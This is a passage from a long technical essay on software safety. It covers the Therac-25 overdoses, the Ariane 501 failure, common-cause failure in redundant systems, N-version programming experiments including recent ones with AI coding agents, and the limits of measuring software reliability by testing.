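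Proper handling of complaints might have stopped the accidents after the first or second. Soon after the first overdose, Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. Users in other hospitals heard nothing about the injury. According to Hager, AECL staff said in Tyler that they knew of no overexposures, although they knew about at least the Hamilton accident.

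Regulators had little information about the Therac-25 at first. The FDA allowed it onto the market after AECL gave notice that it was substantially equivalent to existing products. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to until Congress changed the law in 1990. Canada's radiation protection bureau identified much of the problem, and in November 1985 it asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable and for a full shutdown after dose-rate malfunctions. AECL did not fit the device at the time. Instead of adding the shutdown, it cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

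The missing interlocks explain more of the harm than these other causes. The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison. It had the same editing fault, but its protective circuits blew a fuse instead of allowing a fatal overdose. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. The final correction plan, in July 1987, included hardware to cut off the beam after one excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

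### Was it just bad software?

Many writers think the overdoses can be explained without a new theory of accidents. Haycock, writing forty years after the first overdose, blames "avoidable software programming errors". *Software is infrastructure* (2025) names the race condition as the root cause and stresses that nobody had formally verified the critical code. According to lecture notes from NYU, one design change, an end-to-end consistency check, would have prevented the errors.

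This view has considerable merit. The programmer let tasks share variables without properly synchronizing them, and AECL had no test plan to show the FDA. Formal methods can also find the editing fault. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) describes an automated analysis that found a model of the Therac-25 unsafe when an operator selects the wrong mode and then changes it. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* proposes changing the software to block the "B" key until the flattener is in place. In that model the operator switches from electrons to X-rays, the opposite of what happened in Tyler, but the mismatch between beam and turntable is the same. Both analyses require someone to first state the safety rule that the X-ray beam may fire only with the flattener in position.

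The proposed consistency check is a less complete solution than it seems, because the Therac-25 already had a software check on the turntable's position and the counter made the program skip it. A check protects much better if it doesn't depend on the program it is checking, and such a check would in effect be the interlock that AECL had removed.

Leveson replies that correcting faults one at a time did not make the machine safe. AECL corrected the switches and then the editing fault, but by February 1987 the FDA knew of two software problems besides the counter. Some editing keys could start the beam, and the program could replace a very low prescribed dose with another value without the operator knowing. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) counts at least four coding errors that could have caused an overdose. Leveson thinks standard testing would probably have missed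 the known errors. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she adds that software is not safe or unsafe in itself, since the flaws that killed people on one machine were harmless on another.

The older methods did better when AECL used them again after the accidents. In the new failure mode analysis, its engineers treated any combination of software faults as one event and gave the software no credit for catching its own mistakes. This corresponds to putting the same programming error on both sides of the bath's AND gate. The engineers still had no good estimate of how often the software would fail. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how they gave every software event a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is ten million times the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong energy, if that figure was also per hour. A consultant who read the code found no faulty path in the parts that controlled scanning and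 energy selection, but the code was too complex for him to be confident that there were none. AECL therefore added interlocks for those functions that did not depend on the computer.

So an analyst in 1983 who didn't assume the program was correct could have used a fault tree to show that the machine needed interlocks, without knowing about either programming error. Good programming and such a fault tree might together have prevented all six overdoses. Leveson and Turner call the case unusual because most computer-related accidents they knew of came from mistakes in the requirements. In those accidents the program can meet its specification exactly, so neither better coding nor a search for failed parts will reveal the problem.

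## Redundant hardware and the loss of Ariane 501

The Therac-25 had one computer and no backup against its worst hazards. Rocket builders usually protect against the loss of a computer by fitting more than one, a practice called redundancy. The first Ariane 5, the European Space Agency's new rocket, carried two copies of the unit that measured its movements. On 4 June 1996 both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, although neither was broken, and the rocket broke up near the launch pad.

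### Spares and votes

In standby redundancy, one unit does the work and a spare takes over if it fails. A "hot" spare runs all the time so that it can take over at once. If each unit fails independently with probability p during a mission, both fail with probability p². For p = 0.001, that is one mission in a million.

This figure assumes that something can always identify the working unit, as Malaiya notes in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2* (2020). If two units disagree about a rocket's angle, the readings alone do not show which one is right. A standby system therefore depends heavily on a faulty unit detecting its own fault and taking itself out of service.

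Majority voting avoids this difficulty. Three units do the same calculation, and a voting circuit passes on whatever answer at least two of them give. The mathematician John von Neumann had the original idea, and Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what it could do for a real computer. Suppose the voting circuit never fails. The system then fails if exactly two units fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1 − p), so:

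P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001 this gives about 3 failures in a million missions, more than 300 times fewer than with a single unit. The ideal standby pair fails a third as often as the vote, because both its units must fail, while the vote fails if any two of its three units do. But the vote works without anyone knowing which unit is wrong.

Three units with a vote are less reliable than one if each unit's probability of failure, p, is above 0.5. By the exponential formula, a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time between failures has a 37 per cent chance of lasting. Three such computers with a vote have only a 31 per cent chance, because at least two have to last. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the computer into small modules and tripling each one separately. With 60 equally reliable modules, the chance of lasting rises to 95 per cent.

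The computer that guided the Saturn V moon rocket worked this way, with seven tripled modules. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, it also had detectors that alerted the ground equipment whenever the inputs to a vote differed. Voting hides a single failed copy, and a rocket that takes off with one needs both of the others to work. For p = 0.001, about 2 in 1,000 such missions would fail, twice as many as with no redundancy. The detectors could not catch a design fault shared by all three copies, because the copies would give the same wrong answer.

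### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail together because one cause acts on all of them. In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide such a cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever the parts have in common that exposes them all to the root cause. In one example, two pressure sensors share a tap, and if solids plug it, neither sensor detects high pressure. The coupling factors they list include the same location, the same maintenance staff and the same software.

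The most widely used way to put common causes into a calculation is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta, written β, is the share of a unit's failures that strike all the copies at once. The probability p then splits into a part that affects only one unit, (1 − β)p, and a part that affects every unit, βp. For three units with a vote:

P ≈ 3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is about 2.4 in a million and the second is 100 in a million. The system fails about once in 10,000 missions, which is 34 times the rate calculated by assuming that all failures are independent. Nine-tenths of each unit's failures are independent, but they contribute only about 2 per cent of the risk.

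| Failures per million missions, for p = 0.001 | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ideal standby pair | 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,000 |
| Three units with a vote | 3 | 13 | 102 | 1,000 |

Extra copies shrink only the first term, so no number of them can reduce the probability of failure by a factor of more than 1/β, which is 10 for β = 0.1 and 1 (no reduction) for β = 1.

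Analysts who lack data often estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has 37 questions. It produces values from 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computing part of a system and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores seem arbitrary and are unexplained. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, uses eight factors, one of which is similarity between the units. A system with the worst grade for similarity and the best for everything else gets a β of about 3.6 per cent.

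Such a value of β may be reasonable for the mixture of failures that a pair of identical valves suffers over the years, but it is wrong for a design fault in a program that every copy runs. If the copies receive the same inputs, whatever triggers the fault in one triggers it in all, so β is 1. A fault that takes effect in 1 mission in 10,000 adds 1 in 10,000 to the system's probability of failure, however many copies there are. Small differences in timing may occasionally spare one copy from a fault like the Therac-25's race condition, but engineers can't rely on that.

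### Two units with the same program

Ariane 5 steered with data from an inertial reference system, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's velocity and orientation. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one in hot standby. The main computer used their data to control the engine nozzles and was supposed to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

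The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that both units were still running a function meant for the launch pad. This alignment function works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program calculated the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767.

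Engineers had written the program for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster. The number became too large to fit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine (about 30 seconds after lift-off). The processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction. The program had no code to handle this exception, so the unit shut its processor down.

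The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit, which was running the same program on the same flight, stopped about 0.05 seconds later and sent out a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it treated the pattern as flight data. It calculated a large deviation that had not occurred and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket as designed.

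Investigators retrieved both units from the swamp and savanna east of the pad and read out their memories. They particularly needed the active unit's memory, because the telemetry could send details of a failure only from the first unit to fail. The telemetry's designers had apparently not expected to need details from both.

### How the fault passed the checks

On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which was how long the ground equipment needed to take back control if the countdown stopped in its last seconds. The crew could then restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The Ariane programme used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Inquiry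 Board presumed they thought it unwise to change a program that had worked well. The function would have stopped about ten seconds after it caused both units to fail.

The engineers had also analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted the processor to be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time and believed that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and no justification for it in the source code. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected.

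The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units. The supplier rigorously tested the units against heat, vibration and other environmental stresses, at levels beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested them under a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and ascent. Engineers could have run that test on the ground, using a turntable to reproduce the rotations and simulated signals for the accelerations. The inquiry board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

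The last opportunity to catch the fault was a long series of closed-loop simulated flights, in which most of the control equipment was real and the rocket's simulated response fed back into it. The project first planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models, partly because its engineers considered the units fully qualified already. Their test electronics also could not match the units' precision, and the simulation ran in 6-millisecond steps while the units ran in 1-millisecond steps. Finally, the engineers wanted to simulate equipment failures, which required a model. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky, because the tests were supposed to check the whole system. The models also could not have revealed this failure, because nobody had anticipated it and a model reproduces only the failures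 its developers build in.

### A rule made for broken parts

The conversion error and the unit's response to it together destroyed the rocket. The supplier followed the specification, which required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting it, storing the details and stopping its processor. Restarting in flight was not feasible because the unit could not work out its attitude again after a shutdown.

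The rule of shutting down a unit after an exception makes sense when the unit's hardware is damaged. A unit with a damaged memory chip might send plausible but wrong figures, and with only two units there is no majority to outvote it, so it is better for that unit to shut down and the spare to take over. But when the exception comes from a design fault, the spare has the same fault, and the rule shuts down both units even though their hardware works. The Board called "the bias towards the mitigation of random failure" an underlying theme of Ariane 5's development.

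A single-failure analysis would have supported this bias. An FMEA like the one for the nursing-home bath would list the effect of "inertial unit stops" as "spare takes over". ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises reconsidering which components count as critical, taking into account software failures, especially those that can cause a loss on their own. If two units run the same program, that program is such a component, even though a parts list shows two of everything.

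The Board also found that people working on Ariane 5 assumed software was correct until it was shown to be at fault, and it wanted them to assume software was faulty until it was shown to be correct. AECL had similarly treated the Therac-25's software as correct when it left programming errors out of its fault tree.

The Board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude. That would very probably have saved this flight, because nothing depended on the horizontal bias after lift-off. As a general rule, however, it would also keep a unit with a faulty gyroscope sending, so the main computer would need some other way to recognize bad data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release that accompanied the findings, ESA promised to stop the processors shutting down on a fault, switch off alignment after lift-off, test with real equipment and real trajectories,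 and review how the rocket managed double failures.

### Was it a software error?

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial units. Five months later, Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagreed. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he blamed system engineering, the work that comes before anyone writes a program or designs a circuit: finding out what the system has to do and in what environment, dividing the task among modules, and deciding how large and fast each module has to be. He estimated that the failure cost about 1.9 billion francs, or $370 million, and caused a year's delay.

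Le Lann's main argument is that the conversion routine was correct, but the system's designers had allowed only 16 bits for its result, which was too few. The maximum horizontal bias depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways, and therefore on physics and the chosen trajectory. Programmers could not deduce it from their specification, which did not include it, so a mathematical proof that the software met its specification would not have helped. If the designers had put the same 16-bit conversion on a chip to make it faster, the rocket would have been lost in the same way, and the Board would presumably have reported a hardware design error.

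In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduced the ten faults of his first analysis to one, the lack of a requirement that alignment end at lift-off. The software therefore suited an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that needed alignment in flight. On the next two flights, 502 and 503, alignment was switched off after lift-off, so it no longer mattered whether anyone had corrected the conversion.

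The two diagnoses agree on the sequence of events and are closer than Le Lann's tone suggests. The Board reported that the partners had left out trajectory data, and it recommended including this data in specifications and tests. It also asked for closer cooperation between the partners, with clear authority. These recommendations concern system engineering, although most of the others concern software.

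Le Lann is right that the missing knowledge was about the rocket. The engineers' search for risky conversions supports this, because they asked the right question about the horizontal bias but, without the trajectory, answered it wrongly. The University of Bielefeld's web page *The Ariane 5 Failure* calls his argument compelling but also argues that an explicit inspection would have caught the problem before launch. The two claims are compatible if the inspectors have the trajectory.

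Le Lann's claim that there was a single cause is weaker. The flight would also have survived if the engineers had protected a fifth variable, or if the units had kept running after the exception. Choosing one of these conditions as the root cause is partly a decision about whose methods should change. Le Lann also did not show that his favoured remedy, a method that requires proofs at each stage of system design, would have worked on Ariane 5. The method depends on someone supplying the right range of velocities, which the partners had agreed to leave out.

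The Board wrote that the flight control system had considerable redundancy, and ESA said that the findings did not implicate the system's architecture. Le Lann disagreed, calling two identical units the weakest form of redundancy imaginable. The designers had assumed, without writing it down, that at most one unit would fail and that it would then stop sending data. Both failed, and the second kept sending data. If a faulty unit may send wrong values, the system needs at least three units so that the others can outvote it. Le Lann conceded that a third identical unit would not have saved flight 501, arguing that a fault in the shared design disables every copy, however many there are, once something triggers it.

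β is 1 whether the mistake was in the requirements or in the code, because both are design faults. Le Lann saw two possible remedies. One is to prove that the design contains no such faults, and the other is to use units that differ from one another, for example by having separate teams write the programs. But two teams working from the Ariane 5 specification would both have lacked the trajectory, and both might have decided that 16 bits were enough.

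## Writing the same program several times

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all N versions on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles proposed the method in the 1970s as the software counterpart of tripled hardware. Programs written separately might have different design faults, unlike identical copies.

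### The N-th power

If N versions fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.001, three versions all fail on 1 input in a billion. This calculation is the source of the claim that the whole system's failure probability falls as the N-th power of a single version's.

The claim holds only if the system works as long as one version is right. A majority vote among three versions fails if two are wrong, which happens about 3 times in a million, as with tripled hardware. With five versions, three have to be wrong, which happens about once in 100 million times.

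Numbers like these led people to expect savings. Avizienis suggested combining versions that had not been through verification and validation testing. Others thought a developer could test two versions by running both on huge numbers of inputs and treating matching answers as correct. Someone even proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All these ideas depend on the versions rarely being wrong on the same input.

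### The launch interceptor experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight's students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and Leveson's students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar reflections, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove the ambiguities found in an earlier experiment that used the same problem.

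They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases, and used a different set for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the accepted programs on one million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of service.

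Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1 per cent. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed on 1,255 cases. To compare this with chance, Knight and Leveson used the 27 failure rates to calculate P, the probability that two or more independent programs would fail on the same case. With n cases and K coincidences, the test statistic is:

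z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on about 126 of the one million tests. The observed number was about ten times that, or 100.51 standard deviations higher. A difference of more than 2.33 standard deviations is enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. The gap is much wider for tests on which three or more programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would produce about one such case in two million tests, but there were 704 in one million.

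Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 of the million tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same test about twice (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Those confined to a single program included slips such as typing i instead of j in an array index, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were usually subtler. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because the rest of their code differed,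 but all 37 were among the 231. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on this point and blamed a poor understanding of geometry.

They concluded that independence did not hold for this problem, but said they did not know whether the result extended to others. They advised against using N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

### The critics and the reply

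Avizienis and three of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded nearly five years after the experiment was first published, with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on average on 7 cases in 10,000, while those in one UCLA experiment failed on 27 in 100, although the UCLA test cases may have been harder. All the university experiments had used students. Experience did not obviously help, since the faults of one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience coincided with those of a student who had none.

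The critics also cited their own results from UCLA, where a team had removed 82 faults from six flight-control programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, and two quite different faults can make two programs wrong on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms, which in Knight and Leveson's view made the six programs practically the same design.

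Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. He argued that if three versions give three different answers, the system does not output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no result when it should. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state, as a railway signal does but an aircraft in flight does not.

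The reply is convincing on independence, especially because a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities. But the critics were right that the development process affects how many shared faults remain. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) compares the experiments. As many as four of Knight and Leveson's programs shared the same fault, as did as many as five of NASA's. In two later flight-control experiments, which had stricter rules for coordinating the teams, no fault appeared in more than two programs. Voting among three versions cut the failure rate by a factor of 4 on average in the NASA experiment and by a factor of about 13 in the later flight-control experiment.

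### Some inputs are harder for everyone

A mathematical model from NASA's Langley Research Center explains why programmers who never meet still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could all write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it. If a manager picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is:

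P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the probability that a single version fails. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause a tenth of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. If their failures were independent, the probability would be 1 in a million. Once one version has failed, the input must be one of the 1 per cent, so the other version fails with probability 1 in 10. The result is the same as with a beta factor of 0.1, even though the two programmers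 share only the problem they are solving.

In this example, a vote among three versions fails on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000, which is 3.6 times better than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would be more than 300 times better. Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input that 60 per cent of all versions get wrong, a vote among three fails 65 per cent of the time.

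An input can be hard for reasons other than human misunderstanding. One is what Bishop calls error masking. Suppose an alarm has to sound if any of several conditions is true, and two programs each calculate one of the conditions wrongly. Neither mistake can affect the alarm unless all the other conditions are false. If they are false for 1 input in 10, both programs can fail only on that same tenth of inputs. They then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the internal mistakes are independent. The launch interceptor problem contains many such "or" conditions, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for this effect. The NASA problem had little masking, but the versions still failed together.

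### Different methods, and whether diversity pays

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one population. Littlewood and Miller generalized the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that use different methods. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, then:

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, the two versions never fail together if method A's hard 1 per cent of inputs does not overlap with method B's. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, considers negative covariance unlikely in practice but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

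In the PODS project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a reactor protection system. In a follow-up, researchers switched the faults in early versions of these programs on and off to see which ones caused failures together. Bishop reports that some faults could only turn a 0 into a 1, while others in the corresponding function of another program could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two programs were never wrong at the same time. Other pairs of faults caused failures together far more often than they would have if they were independent. A manager cannot learn from the experiment how to choose methods that will produce the first kind of pair.

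Writing several versions may be worth the cost even if their failures are not independent. A vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs fails on average on 37 cases in a million, about one-nineteenth as many as a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only about 1 case in a million. In 1997 Hatton argued that developing three versions of ordinary quality is a better use of effort than spending the same total effort on one version. He also thought the advantage would grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

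Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked the second idea against existing data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 at first, but after they had removed nine programs it stayed between 25 and 92 until the vote no longer failed. This roughly supports Hatton. In NASA's data, however, the gain was 64 in a test condition where a single version failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, but only 2 in one where it failed on 38 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting trends are enough to show that a developer cannot count on the gain growing as the versions improve.

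### Versions written by coding agents

Hiring several teams is expensive, but an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and tests code largely by itself, can produce another version cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch interceptor experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each asked to write one program. Forty-eight produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance cases. Most of the others did not produce the required file.

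Of the 48 programs, 27 passed all one million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). One mistake caused most of these coincidences. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle this is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several agents.

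Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times. Sixty-eight per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look more effective against shared faults than it was. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. These cases would account for about 157 of the average 387 failures per program, and most of the rest came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Voting removes almost all of that program's other failures, because two sound programs can always outvote it. But voting reduces the failures on the 419 shared cases only from 157 to 131, or by a sixth.

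In the other experiment, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve large language models (LLMs) write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. The average probability of passing every test for a problem was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five.

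To separate the effect of dependence from the quality of the programs, they divided the gain from voting by the gain expected if the failures were independent. The ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half of the expected gain. When all the versions came from the same model, the ratios were only 0.27 and 0.24. Varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all.

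Different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on a grid's overall dimensions when its layout mattered.

These results are less favorable to Hatton's argument. The best single model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98, and the best pair reached 0.97, so a developer who knew which model was best would have done better to use it alone. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they chose problems of medium difficulty to get enough failures to compare. The stronger models in their sample overlapped less with the others, so a group of very strong models might do better. But the newer models that Ron and colleagues used still made the same mistake about the circle.

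### Diverse software in service

Airbus used two programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps of the A310. The system continuously compares their outputs and disconnects if they differ by more than a set amount for too long. Backup procedures then allow the aircraft to land safely. Later Airbus flight controls use pairs of computers running different software, with one computer monitoring the other. If the two disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

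None of these systems depends on a majority among three versions. Two versions are enough if the system can do something safe when they disagree, and the pair is then dangerous only if both are wrong in a way that the comparison misses. Bishop calculates that if 90 per cent of versions are free of faults and versions are faulty independently of one another, both members of a pair are faulty in 1 case in 100, while a group of three lacks a fault-free majority in about 3 in 100.

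Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of the whole fleet, which engineers usually translate as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) find clear evidence that diversity makes a system somewhat more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much. They also consider it hard to establish how reliable any particular diverse system is.

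Bishop regards diverse software as a useful safeguard against the few design faults that remain after careful development. He recommends it mainly where engineers know the requirements well, as in railway signalling. When the PODS teams tested their reactor programs against one another, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification. If a flaw in the specification leads every team to make the same mistake, as Ariane 5's could have done, comparing the programs will not reveal it. Bishop therefore prefers, where possible, to add a second system that achieves the same protection by different means. The CANDU nuclear reactor, for example, has two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can stop the reactor on its own.

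## Putting a failure probability on software

A fault tree needs a probability for every basic event, including "the program sends the wrong command". Before regulators let a program fly an airliner or shut down a reactor, they also want to know how often it will fail. A program has a failure rate in a useful sense. Testers can measure that rate if it is not too low, but the most dangerous machines require rates far too low to measure.

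### Random inputs, fixed responses

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concede that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or doesn't. They still model its failures as random events because its inputs arrive unpredictably.

Suppose that each input causes a failure with the same probability p, and that K inputs arrive per hour. In t hours the program handles Kt inputs, and the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Kt times. For small p, the probability of at least one failure is then very nearly:

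P(t) = 1 − exp(−Ktp)

This is the exponential formula that Bell's engineers used for the Minuteman circuits, with λ = Kp. Here, though, p depends on the inputs as much as on the program. The bath program that kept using an old temperature when its thermometer sent an error signal would almost never fail in a home with a sound thermometer, but might fail weekly in one with a loose cable.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent samples of those the program will receive in service. The inputs to the 10,000 heater controllers were not independent because every controller went through the same dates, so the extra copies added no evidence about how the program handles dates.

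### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for a life-critical system, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 during the mission. To meet the requirement, each input can have at most a 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ probability of causing a failure.

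Testers can divide the hours among several copies of the system if each copy gets its own inputs. Ten copies would still need about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli say that projects can rarely afford more than ten copies, and that a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

Testers can show sooner that a failure rate is below a limit if no failures occur. A program with a failure probability of p per test will pass n tests in a row with a probability of about exp(−np), which drops to 5 per cent when np is 3 and to 1 per cent when np is 4.6. A tester therefore needs 3/p tests without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, and 4.6/p tests for 99 per cent confidence. The limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which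 would require at least 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours.

Voting among separately written programs does not avoid the problem. Such programs do not fail independently, so testers would have to measure directly how often they fail together, and that rate has to be as low as the failure rate required of the whole system.

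### Extrapolating from corrected faults

Developers usually test a program until it fails, correct the fault and test again, and failures become rarer over time. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to this failure history. Developers use it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version at length.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. The failure probability per input of one program, called A1, developed like this:

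| Faults removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

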